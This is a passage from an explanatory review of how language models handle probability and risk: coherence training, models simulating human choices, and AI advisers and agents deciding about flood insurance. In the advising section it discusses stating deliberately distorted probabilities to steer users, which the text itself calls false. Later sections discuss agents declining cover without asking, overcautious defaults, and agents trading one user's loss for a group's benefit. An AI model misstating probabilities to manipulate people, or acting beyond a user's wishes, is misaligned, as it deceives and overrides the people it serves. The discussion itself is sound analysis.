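Log-odds give more weight to differences between small probabilities, since moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. But Potash kept the correct answers to the main questions between 10% and 90%, and raised any stated probability below 1% to 1% before comparing, so a model that said 0.01% directly and implied 0.9% through its other answers would show no gap. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test, the rarest events would have a chance of about 16% if returns followed a bell curve. These audits therefore provide very little evidence about whether models are coherent where human probability weighting is strongest.

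### Training for coherence

Because a Dutch book requires no record of outcomes, developers could in principle use its size as a penalty in training. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this and extends the idea from probabilities to choices. A theorem by Sydney Afriat gives a test of whether purchases at different prices fit some utility function. Another, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives a test of whether investments that pay off in different states of the world fit some combination of beliefs and a risk-averse utility function. In each case, a computer can measure how badly the choices fail the test, and training could push that number towards zero without anyone specifying what the model should believe or want.

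Andrews reports no training experiments, and stresses that a model could satisfy all the conditions with terrible beliefs or goals. The last test can also miss probability weighting, because it accepts any beliefs that fit the model's choices. A model that always acted as if a state with a 1% chance had a 5.5% chance, and the other state a 94.5% chance, would pass. To catch this, a developer would have to compare the model's choices with the probability it states.

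Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models of only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters against Dutch books. Checking every logical relation among many statements is intractable in general, so the opponent in these experiments may bet only on small groups of statements, such as a statement and its negation or the same statement in two question formats.

Dragonevskiy's argument for including two formats starts from the training text. Suppose writers who use one style assert a claim 60% of the time, and writers who use another assert it 40% of the time. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in the first style and 40% in the second. If the model trades at those probabilities, an opponent can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell it back for 60 and keep 20 cents. More data or a larger model would not remove this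 opportunity. The difference is correct if the model is simulating those writers, but it is a fault if the model is answering a user's question, because the user's style is no evidence about the claim.

The first experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to minimise both the opponent's profit and its own errors on factual questions. The median profit from betting on a statement and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent by sacrificing accuracy. The failures Dragonevskiy found included a model that assigned 50% to every statement and a model whose extreme probabilities were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

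Penalizing inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth value was known mostly solved this. The table compares ten runs of the full method with ten runs trained only on the factual questions, and with runs that used the accuracy penalty but no opponent.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
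| With accuracy penalty and opponent | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with the full method and 83% with factual training alone, so the added coherence did not visibly reduce accuracy. The accuracy penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the opponent reduced contradictions between formats. The method also worked on a second model family. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed with the original settings, but none collapsed in a small follow-up with adjusted settings.

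These experiments also weaken the case for label-free training, because the accuracy penalty needs statements already known to be true or false. And they show that an audit can make a model look better than it is. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent by the main measure, but it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Such a model easily passes a negation test, whether or not its answers are right.

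### Agreement between probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models to choose in line with the probabilities they state. They first asked for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning any decision. In a fresh session, they gave the same evidence along with the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and asked for both a probability and a choice. Expected utility says to act when

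p ≥ cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If unnecessary support for the student costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. Each decision appeared in eight forms with the same threshold, including an intervention, an insurance purchase and a bet.

Before training, when six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points once costs appeared, even though the evidence had not changed, which is more than random variation would explain. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent in this respect.

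The training examples paired each model's own original probability with the choice that maximises expected utility at that probability. Training on short answers reduced both kinds of error for every model. Models that learned to write out the calculation did better still on familiar forms of the decision, and the best three contradicted their stated probabilities in fewer than 2% of choices. They had more trouble with unfamiliar forms. When training left out a whole class, such as insurance and intervention together, models trained on short answers still chose wrongly 16% to 43% of the time. Models found it harder to preserve the original probability in unfamiliar subjects than in unfamiliar forms, so preserving a probability and choosing consistently with it seem to be partly separate skills.

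Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in half of the questions with irrelevant details of the same length. A coherent adviser should decline to choose in those cases. When the models answered briefly and without training, none handled more than 30% of the full set of questions correctly. The best arrangement used one trained model to spot missing costs and another to decide the complete cases, and it was right 88% to 99% of the time for five of the six models.

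This training would remove human probability weights from a model's decisions, at least where the weights change the choice. The student example is equivalent to paying a $100 premium to insure against a $1,100 loss. Someone who values money linearly and has the 1992 weights for losses would pay the premium at any risk above about 3.6%, because a 3.6% chance gets a weight of 9.1%. Under the training, buying the insurance at a risk between 3.6% and 9.1% counts as an error. Yamin and colleagues did not fit weighting functions, so it is unclear how many of the original errors came from such weights and how many from confusion. Their thresholds run from 9.1% to 90.9%, and nobody has shown that a model trained on them would also choose consistently when the risk is one in a thousand.

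## Tests of models as stand-ins for people

Training a model to choose by expected value makes it worse at simulating customers who don't. Suppose an insurer wants to know how many people would pay $7 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $100. The expected loss is $5, so simulated customers who maximise expected value all refuse. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment would have paid $8, so at least half of those students would buy. Insurers have to charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs, and lottery operators have to charge more than a ticket's expected value, so the simulation would predict that nobody buys insurance or lottery tickets.

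A simulation of risk-taking also has to match the spread of people's choices, not just the typical choice. Suppose five people value a lottery ticket at $5, $8, $14, $20 and $30. If a simulation gives all five the median value of $14, it predicts five sales at a price of $14 and none at $15. In fact, three people would buy at $14 and two at $15. For some purposes, a simulation also has to predict which person makes which choice, or how choices change when the odds or prices do.

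### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions in the role of a particular person, using information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Americans with their twins. Each twin, usually GPT-4.1, received its person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, including tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. People and twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news story.

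Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
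| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers helped the model rank people but hardly brought its answers closer to each person's own. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, the same fault as in the ticket example. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from a survey of only about ten people.

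Some of this reflects how hard people are to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on people's answers to the same question it had to predict. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, did as well as that model did when trained on about 180 people.

The twins were also too rational. They showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked and more often chose the textbook answer. They did not show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third product changes people's choice between the first two. They showed a strong default effect, a tendency to keep the preselected option, on a question from a famous experiment, but the effect disappeared on a new question. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data described the famous version.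 The same could easily happen with the fourfold pattern, so a simulation that reproduces it on the published gambles may still fail to predict people's choices about a new insurance policy.

None of this measured probability weighting. Zhang and Ma (2026) came closer in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, which tested twins of 2,058 people from the same pool on 17 tasks, 16 of them classic tests of heuristics and biases. Their six models were 68% to 72% accurate but reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample.

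One task tested probability matching, which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If 70% of the cards in a deck are red, someone who guesses red for 70% of them will be right only 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. All six models chose the better strategy, compared with 30% of people. None of the models showed denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a chance by the number of winning tickets instead of their share, which can make 8 winners in 100 look better than 1 in 10. In a question about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the reported refusal rates for five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, so a health agency that relied on those models would greatly underestimate refusals.

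The twins avoided some human mistakes about chances in these tests, but the results don't determine their γ. Someone with the 1992 weights still prefers a 10% chance of a prize to an 8% chance of it, because the weighting curve always rises. A model could therefore pass both tests and still overpay for a lottery ticket.

To restore the missing spread, Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to personality questions so that each option was as common as it was among people. This lowered the correlation between individual people and their twins.

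### Three thousand simulated commuters

Prompts can also be written to introduce variety. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, a 2025 paper from NatWest and University College London, asked GPT-4o for the cash equivalents of gambles and found it risk-neutral. When the prompt described a personality, the model became risk-averse or risk-seeking, and openness to experience had the largest influence, as it does in people. The researchers fitted all of prospect theory's parameters, including γ, but analysed personality in relation to risk aversion and loss aversion.

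Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers, 300 for each of ten profiles, such as a cautious retired worker on the way to hospital and a video blogger who embraces uncertainty. Each traveller chose between two routes with the same average journey time, one steadier than the other. In five cases, every journey met the 45-minute limit and arriving earlier was better. Travellers took the steadier route 63% to 68% of the time in these cases. In another five, they could only be on time or late, and they took the steadier route 25% to 48% of the time. Prospect theory predicts this change from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses.

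Han and colleagues gave GPT-5 no prospect-theory parameters, but they described each profile's attitude to risk and how it should affect the choice. The overall caution over gains therefore depends on the profiles they wrote. For gains, the five cautious profiles took the steadier route 90% of the time, the three neutral ones 69% and the two adventurous ones never, which averages to 66%. If two profiles had been cautious and five adventurous, the same rates would give 39%, and the simulated public would look risk-seeking.

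The change between gains and losses is better evidence, because the profiles don't determine it. The share taking the steadier route fell from 90% for gains to 56% for losses among cautious travellers, and from 69% to 34% among neutral ones. But in every loss case, the more variable route also had the better chance of arriving on time, at 30% against zero in the most extreme case, so someone who hates being late would take it without distorting any probability.

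Han and colleagues fixed the probability-weighting parameter γ at 0.74, a figure from an earlier study of people, and fitted only the value function and loss aversion. The lowest nonzero probability was 5%. They then used the parameters from the simulation to predict real people's choices in an older route experiment. The total squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 and 0.100 for parameters estimated from two experiments with people. That is encouraging, but it rests on four conditions with two routes each. In one condition, the simulation's parameters predicted that 44% of people would take a route that only about a quarter took, judging by the reported error.

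### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Researchers can train a model on what people did instead of prompting a general-purpose model to act human. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. Training scored the model only on predicting the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions.

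Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur read each person's session up to a given choice, including their earlier choices, and gave a probability to every possible response. Each model's score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual response. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

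Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did in three tasks missing from its training data. One was a familiar learning task with a new story about magic carpets, another added a third option to a task that had two, and the third tested logical reasoning, a subject absent from Psych-101. None involved gambles with stated odds. Prospect theory was among the specialised models, but Binz and colleagues compared only how well each model predicted choices and did not estimate a weighting function for Centaur.

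The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices while each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that researchers usually fit such specialised models to each person separately. Their main criticism, though, is that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than simulating the person from the start.

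Suppose someone accepts a gamble 50 times and then, after its price rises, refuses it 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the rule has to generate the choices itself, it will keep accepting the gamble even after the price rises. An insurer who wants to know how customers will respond to higher premiums needs a simulation that can produce such a change in behavior.

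Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in a task with two options that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, with the odds swapped halfway through. Centaur had predicted the choices in their test data better than Llama had, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The test data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so the result is clearer evidence of a gap between predicting choices and generating them than of a departure from human behaviour.

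They also used human data from a task in which players have either one free choice or six. With six, people explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same task and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. A simulated player can earn a human score without responding to the number of choices left, but the two findings about Centaur's exploration are harder to reconcile.

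Centaur's training did not solve the problem of simulating particular people either. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than those built on GPT models. The researchers suggest that Centaur's older base model or the format of their questions may explain the result.

### A small model trained on arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model of about 10 million parameters without any human text. They used a million calculations of the kind needed to find expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version, the numbers appeared as often as they do in everyday life: probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and small amounts of money were much more frequent than large ones. In another, probabilities and amounts were evenly spread.

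Zhu and colleagues gave the model the expected-value calculations for each pair of gambles, recorded its internal activity, and used a regression on that activity to predict the share of people who had chosen each option. The model itself never chose between gambles. The human data came from a collection of about 13,000 problems. The researchers fitted the regression to nine-tenths of the problems and used it to predict choices in the rest.

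| Source of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday numbers | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal activity | 54.0% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 33.1% |
| Neural network trained only on human choices | 62.3% |

Prospect theory explained 51.5% when fitted to all the problems at once. Fitting it this way can only raise its score, so the arithmetic model's advantage is real. However, the regression had hundreds of inputs, while prospect theory has only a few parameters.

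Zhu and colleagues looked for a weighting function in the model's internal representations rather than in its choices. They reduced its representations of the probabilities from 0 to 1 to positions on a single line, and fitted the 1992 formula to those positions. This gave γ = 0.58, very close to the human 0.61. But the version trained on evenly spread numbers, rather than everyday ones, had a less human-looking curve and predicted people's choices almost as well. The curve therefore can't account for much of the model's success, and its similarity to the human curve doesn't show that everyday numbers are the source of human weighting.

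The Llama 3 results are another reason for caution. In the analysis without held-out problems, the model's internal activity explained 66% of the variation in human choices, while its stated choices explained only 14%. A regression trained on human data can find human tendencies in a model's internal activity even when the model's answers don't show them. Zhu and colleagues' method predicts people well, but a user who just asks such a model to play a customer won't get the same accuracy.

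### Whether prediction is enough

Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the case for treating Centaur as a theory of the mind relies on inferring similar underlying processes from similar behaviour. That inference is weak, since very different processes can produce the same choices. Namazova and colleagues, though also critical, reply that a simulator doesn't need to explain anything. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and chemists still find it useful.

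This reply is right for an insurer who wants to know next month's sales at the current price, but it is less convincing for one who plans to change something. Suppose people overpay for a policy partly because the odds confuse them, as Oprea's experiments with riskless "mirrors" suggest, and the insurer is about to print the odds more clearly. A simulation of confused customers would predict lower sales, while a simulation of customers with a settled dislike of risk would not. Both could fit the existing sales perfectly. To choose between them, the insurer needs data on what people do when the odds are clearer, but doesn't need a theory of the mind.

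Average choices also don't show whether the same people choose an option each time. Suppose that half the people in each of two towns buy a lottery ticket every week. In the first town, the same half buys each time, so 50% of residents have bought at least one ticket after four weeks. In the second, everyone decides each week by tossing a coin, so the figure is about 94%. Only the first town has a group of regular gamblers, which might concern a health service. Zhu and colleagues predicted the share of people choosing each option, so even perfect predictions would be the same for both towns.

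How much testing a model needs therefore depends on its use. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which favours models like Centaur for generating synthetic data, says that researchers must keep checking any simulator against human data it hasn't seen. For risk-taking, those data should include new gambles, and the prompt should contain no human choices that the model could copy. The comparison should cover the whole range of cash equivalents and how they change with the odds. A simulation meant to forecast demand for flood insurance also needs to be tested on losses with chances of 1% and below, because a model can match people at 5% and still give rarer events very different weights.

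## Advising people and choosing on their behalf

An adviser has to help a homeowner decide whether to buy flood cover, whereas an insurer needs to predict what homeowners will do. Suppose a homeowner faces a 5% chance this year of a flood that would cost $10,000, and insurance against it costs $700. The expected loss is $500, so someone who goes by expected value would decline the policy. Someone who also values money linearly, but has the 1992 weights for losses, gives the 5% chance a weight of 11% and would pay up to about $1,110. An AI system can tell the homeowner the probability and leave the decision to them, or decide for them.

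### Correcting the numbers people see

If people give a stated 5% too much weight, an adviser could state a smaller number. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). They trained neural networks to make predictions, calibrated the probabilities against past outcomes, and then replaced each probability p with the number that people would weight as p. To find that number, they inverted the 1992 formula with γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey.

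In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts for 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. Good decisions earned small bonuses. Four groups saw the raw probabilities, the calibrated ones, or a corrected version of either, and a fifth saw corrected numbers paired with random outcomes.

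Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. When Nizri and colleagues also added the correction, the average correlation was significantly higher than with any other version, except that in the loan task it did not clearly beat the correction applied to raw probabilities. People reported about the same trust in every version except the random one. This fits a 2022 finding by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, cited by Nizri and colleagues, that people's trust in a model depends much more on its stated and observed accuracy than on the confidence level given for each prediction.

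A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Someone who rated every cancellation one point too high would have the same correlation as someone who rated them sensibly, and nobody can say what the right rating is for a 30% chance of rain. Other researchers do think that distorted advice can improve judgement. Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Honda and Kagawa suggest that an AI with a bias opposite to its user's may help more than a highly accurate one.

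For the flood, the size of the correction depends heavily on γ.

| γ | Weight people give a stated 5% | Number to state so that the weight is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (1992, gains) | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.69 (1992, losses) | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.71 (Nizri and colleagues) | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 (no distortion) | 5% | 5% |

An adviser who uses the estimate for losses would tell the homeowner that the chance of a flood is 1.4%. The homeowner would then give the flood a weight of 5%, value the policy at $500 and decline it at $700, the choice that maximizes expected value.

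But the statement is false. Among homeowners who hear "1.4%", floods would be more than three times as common as the adviser said. The corrected probabilities also don't always add up to 100%. With γ = 0.71, a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain both become 56%. Near certainty, Nizri and colleagues' approximate formula can exceed 100%, turning a 95% chance into 100.7%. An adviser could make the probabilities add up by correcting only the chance of a flood and subtracting it from 100% to get the chance of no flood, but both figures would still be wrong.

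People also differ in how they weight probabilities. A homeowner who weights them linearly and hears "1.4%" would pay at most $140 for the policy. If the government subsidised the premium down to $300, they would turn down cover worth $500 on average, because the adviser had corrected a distortion they didn't have. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that they used one standard γ for everyone and suggest estimating it for each domain or population. But estimates vary a lot with the method of eliciting choices, so even a γ estimated from one person's choices between laboratory gambles might not apply to their decisions about flood insurance.

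A more serious problem is that the curve comes from people's choices, but Nizri and colleagues treat it as a description of how likely people think an event is. On their reading, someone who sees "90%" believes something closer to 80%. If a homeowner understands the 5% and wants to pay extra to remove the risk, the correction gives them a false belief in order to override their preference. If they have misread the number, the adviser can explain it, for instance by saying that about 5 in 100 such homes will flood this year.

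### Agents that copy their user and agents with fixed attitudes

If the homeowner hands the whole decision to an agent, changing the stated probability no longer helps, because the agent needs its own risk attitude. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, describes two ways to give it one. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developers have set or tightly limited, and the user picks a tool much as they would pick an investment fund.

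The choice between proxies and tools depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. If they are only a strategy for getting money, the homeowner has no complaint against an agent that skips the insurance and turns out to be right. If the homeowner cares about the risk itself, they have a complaint even in a dry year, because they did not want to spend it exposed to a $10,000 loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view favours tools and the second favours proxies. They also point out that a person's risk attitudes can conflict. Someone who avoids risk in each investment may end up with too little to retire on, which they also wanted to avoid.

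A proposed model for these tools is the menu of funds in an American retirement plan. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. Developers could publish similar records for AI agents that buy insurance, showing how much each type's users had paid in premiums and lost in uninsured floods. A developer could also let an agent copy its user, but only within reasonable limits.

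Clatterbuck and colleagues focus mainly on people who want to avoid the worst outcomes and so, unlike people with human probability weights, are not drawn to lottery tickets. They note that it is hard to tell whether people treat small probabilities differently because of their attitude to risk or because they reason badly about probability, so a proxy may copy people's mistakes as well as their attitudes to risk.

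### Finding out what the user wants

A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues consider asking users directly, observing their behaviour and giving them hypothetical choices. They warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. They also advise against assuming that any one formal theory of risk describes the user.

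A standard test by Charles Holt and Susan Laury illustrates the difficulty. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who goes by expected value chooses the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches. In Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of people were risk-averse, meaning they switched later.

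Suppose the homeowner chooses the safer gamble five times. These choices fit both the 1992 weights with linear utility for money and linear probability weights with a utility of x^0.7. An agent that assumes the first explanation would pay up to $1,110 for the flood policy. An agent that assumes the second, and applies the utility function to the homeowner's total savings of $15,000, would pay only about $570. If the policy costs $700, the first agent buys it and the second doesn't, although both used the same answers. Because the test's lowest probability is 10%, the answers are weak evidence of how the homeowner weights a 5% chance.

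Feedback during use could help. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent might tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions. Unlike a simple satisfaction rating, this question separates the quality of the decision from its result. But just after a bad outcome is still a poor time to ask, because the recent experience can distort the user's answer, as a flood can distort someone's view of flood insurance.

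### Who answers for an uninsured flood

If the agent declines the policy and the house floods, someone has to be held responsible for the loss. Technology ethicists worry about a "responsibility gap", in which the developer couldn't control the decision, the user didn't make it, and it makes no sense to blame the software. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks people can usually close the gap by looking at who was supervising the software.

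Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. The person in the car may be accountable if they were told to supervise it and take over when necessary. In the other, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Google bears at least part of the responsibility if the passenger could not supervise the car and its designers monitored its performance. By the same reasoning, a homeowner who approves the agent's plan to go uninsured shares responsibility for it. The developer bears more of the responsibility if the agent declines policies without asking, based on an attitude to risk that the developer chose.

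Developers have reason to prefer a cautious default. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss Buchak's principle that when we choose for someone whose risk attitude is unknown, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's example, the rear seat belts break in a car used for a car pool. The driver should get everyone's permission before driving them without belts, but doesn't need permission to have the belts repaired and arrive late.

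Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also cost people money. If a cautious agent buys the $700 policy every year for someone who would rather have gone without, that person loses an average of $200 a year, or $6,000 over 30 years. These losses attract less blame than uninsured flood damage because nobody notices them. A developer worried about lawsuits and bad publicity may therefore sell agents that are more cautious than their users want.

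### One agent, many homeowners

A homeowner makes this decision once a year, but a popular agent may make it for thousands of people at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent's designers should consider one household's choice at a time if it stands in for each user, but the combined effect of all the choices if it stands in for whoever is responsible for all the agents. In an article for the London School of Economics, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma argues that the two views can lead to different choices wherever there is risk, even if no user's outcome affects another's.

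Suppose the agent leaves 10,000 homes uninsured, and they flood independently. One home's loss has a standard deviation of about $2,180, but the average loss across all of them has a standard deviation of only $22, so it will almost certainly be close to $500. Buying every policy would therefore cost the group about $2 million more than going without. Even a very cautious decision-maker who considered the homes as a group would decline the policies.

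The argument works for a landlord who owns all 10,000 houses, but not for 10,000 separate owners. However predictable the total loss is, about 500 of them will lose $10,000 each unless they all agree in advance to share the losses, as they would through insurance. Without such an arrangement, an agent that declines cover for the good of the group saves the other users money at the expense of those who suffer the losses.

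Correlated risks weaken the argument even for the landlord. If σ is the standard deviation of one home's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two homes, the standard deviation of the average over n homes is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about $690 instead of $22, and adding more homes barely reduces it. If all the houses stand beside one river and flood together, pooling doesn't reduce the risk at all. The agent can also create correlation by making the same mistake for everyone. If it puts the chance of a flood at 5% when the true figure is 8%, the average loss is $800, which is more than the premium.

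Copying each user doesn't avoid the problem, because people's attitudes to small and large risks are hard to reconcile. In the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar, Thoma points out that such combinations are irrational under expected utility theory, but that the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change. Suppose the homeowner would pay up to $7 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $100. If an agent models this choice with an exponential utility function, under which attitudes to a given bet don't depend on wealth, it will conclude that the homeowner would pay up to about $9,560 for the flood policy. That is an absurd price for $10,000 of cover against a 5% risk. The agent could instead treat the $7 as a mistake, but then it would no longer simply be copying its user.

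### Training an agent to a chosen attitude

Once someone has chosen an attitude, developers can train a model to have it, at least in a narrow setting. Buchanan and Foster scored portfolios with an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − b(μ² + σ²)

where a larger b means more aversion to risk. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one towards b = 0.0001, which is close to risk-neutral, and one towards b = 0.0045. Given a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or a return of 7% with a standard deviation of 30%, the first target favours the riskier portfolio and the second favours the safer one.

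On choices that the models had not seen in training, the estimates of b were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall slightly outside the intervals calculated from their standard errors. The estimates missed the targets by 13% and 1%, which would still rarely change a choice. Training also made the model more consistent. When both options were the same portfolio, the trained copies chose almost evenly, while the original leaned towards one label.

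The models answered with a single token and chose only between portfolios, so the result may not extend to an agent that reasons at length about a flood. The scoring formula is also too simple to express human probability weights. It uses only the mean and standard deviation, so it gives the same score to a small chance of a large gain and a small chance of a large loss if those two numbers match. Human weights make people seek the first and avoid the second. Nobody in this experiment tried to train a model to use a weighting function.

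### Keeping probabilities and preferences apart

Training an attitude into a model also fixes it for every user, although users want different things. The alternative is to train the model to state calibrated probabilities and apply each person's preferences afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses when this separation is better.

For the flood policy, the second step is the kind of cost threshold that Yamin and colleagues trained models to apply. Unnecessary cover costs $700, and going without when the house floods costs $9,300 more than having bought the policy, so someone who values money linearly should buy if the chance of a flood is at least

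700 / (700 + 9,300) = 7%

At a 5% flood risk, they decline. A neighbour with the same risk has total savings of $15,000 and a utility equal to the logarithm of what remains. The neighbour's threshold is about 4.4%, so they should buy. Both use the same undistorted probability, and their decisions differ only because the loss would affect them differently.

A developer could instead build the first homeowner's costs into training by penalising missed floods about 13 times (9,300/700) as heavily as false alarms. A model that learned perfectly would then report a 5% chance as 41% and a 7% chance as 50%, and the homeowner would buy whenever the reported chance reached 50%. The homeowner's decisions would be the same, but the neighbour couldn't use the 41% without knowing how training weighted the two errors.

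Gans argues that the problem gets worse because learning is never perfect. Developers usually add penalties for complexity, which pull a model's outputs towards the middle. When those penalties interact with the cost weights, the model can stop distinguishing cases that matter. Suppose half the homes in a district have a 2% chance of flooding and half have a 10% chance. If the model distinguishes the two groups, linear-money owners insure only the riskier half, and the average cost across all the homes is $450. If training merges the groups into one at 6%, which no later adjustment can undo, nobody buys insurance and the average cost rises to $600.

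Gans proves a general version of this. If building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the model during training, the model's probabilities bunch closer to the average, and no expected-utility maximiser is better off as a result. Gans also shows that this condition can fail for common choices of cost weights, and building in preferences might then even make the model more informative. The theorem covers only people who maximise expected utility, which excludes a homeowner who wants the agent to respect human probability weights.

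The main argument against separation is that people may not apply the threshold correctly. Gans finds that if working with probabilities takes too much effort, a system that builds in people's preferences and recommends an action can leave them better off. Nizri and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by changing the numbers. But a language model can do the calculation for the user. It can present the chance of a flood, 5%, alongside the chance above which the policy is worth its price, which is 7% for someone who can easily absorb the loss and 4.4% for someone with $15,000 in savings. A homeowner with ample savings who still wants the policy at 5% can then buy it knowing that they are paying about $200 for peace of mind.

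Gans treats RLHF as another way of building preferences into a model. RLHF improves answers when the raters' goals match the users' and stay the same. When users' goals differ, training towards a single reward makes the model less useful to users whose goals the reward doesn't reflect. For example, if the raters approve of insurance, the model could end up recommending the flood policy to both neighbours.

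Separation also requires the model to keep its probability fixed when it learns what is at stake. Yamin and colleagues' small models often failed to do this before training. A shift of even three percentage points would change the decision for either neighbour. A developer can guard against this by getting the flood probability in a session that doesn't mention the premium, then passing only that number to the step that compares it with the threshold.
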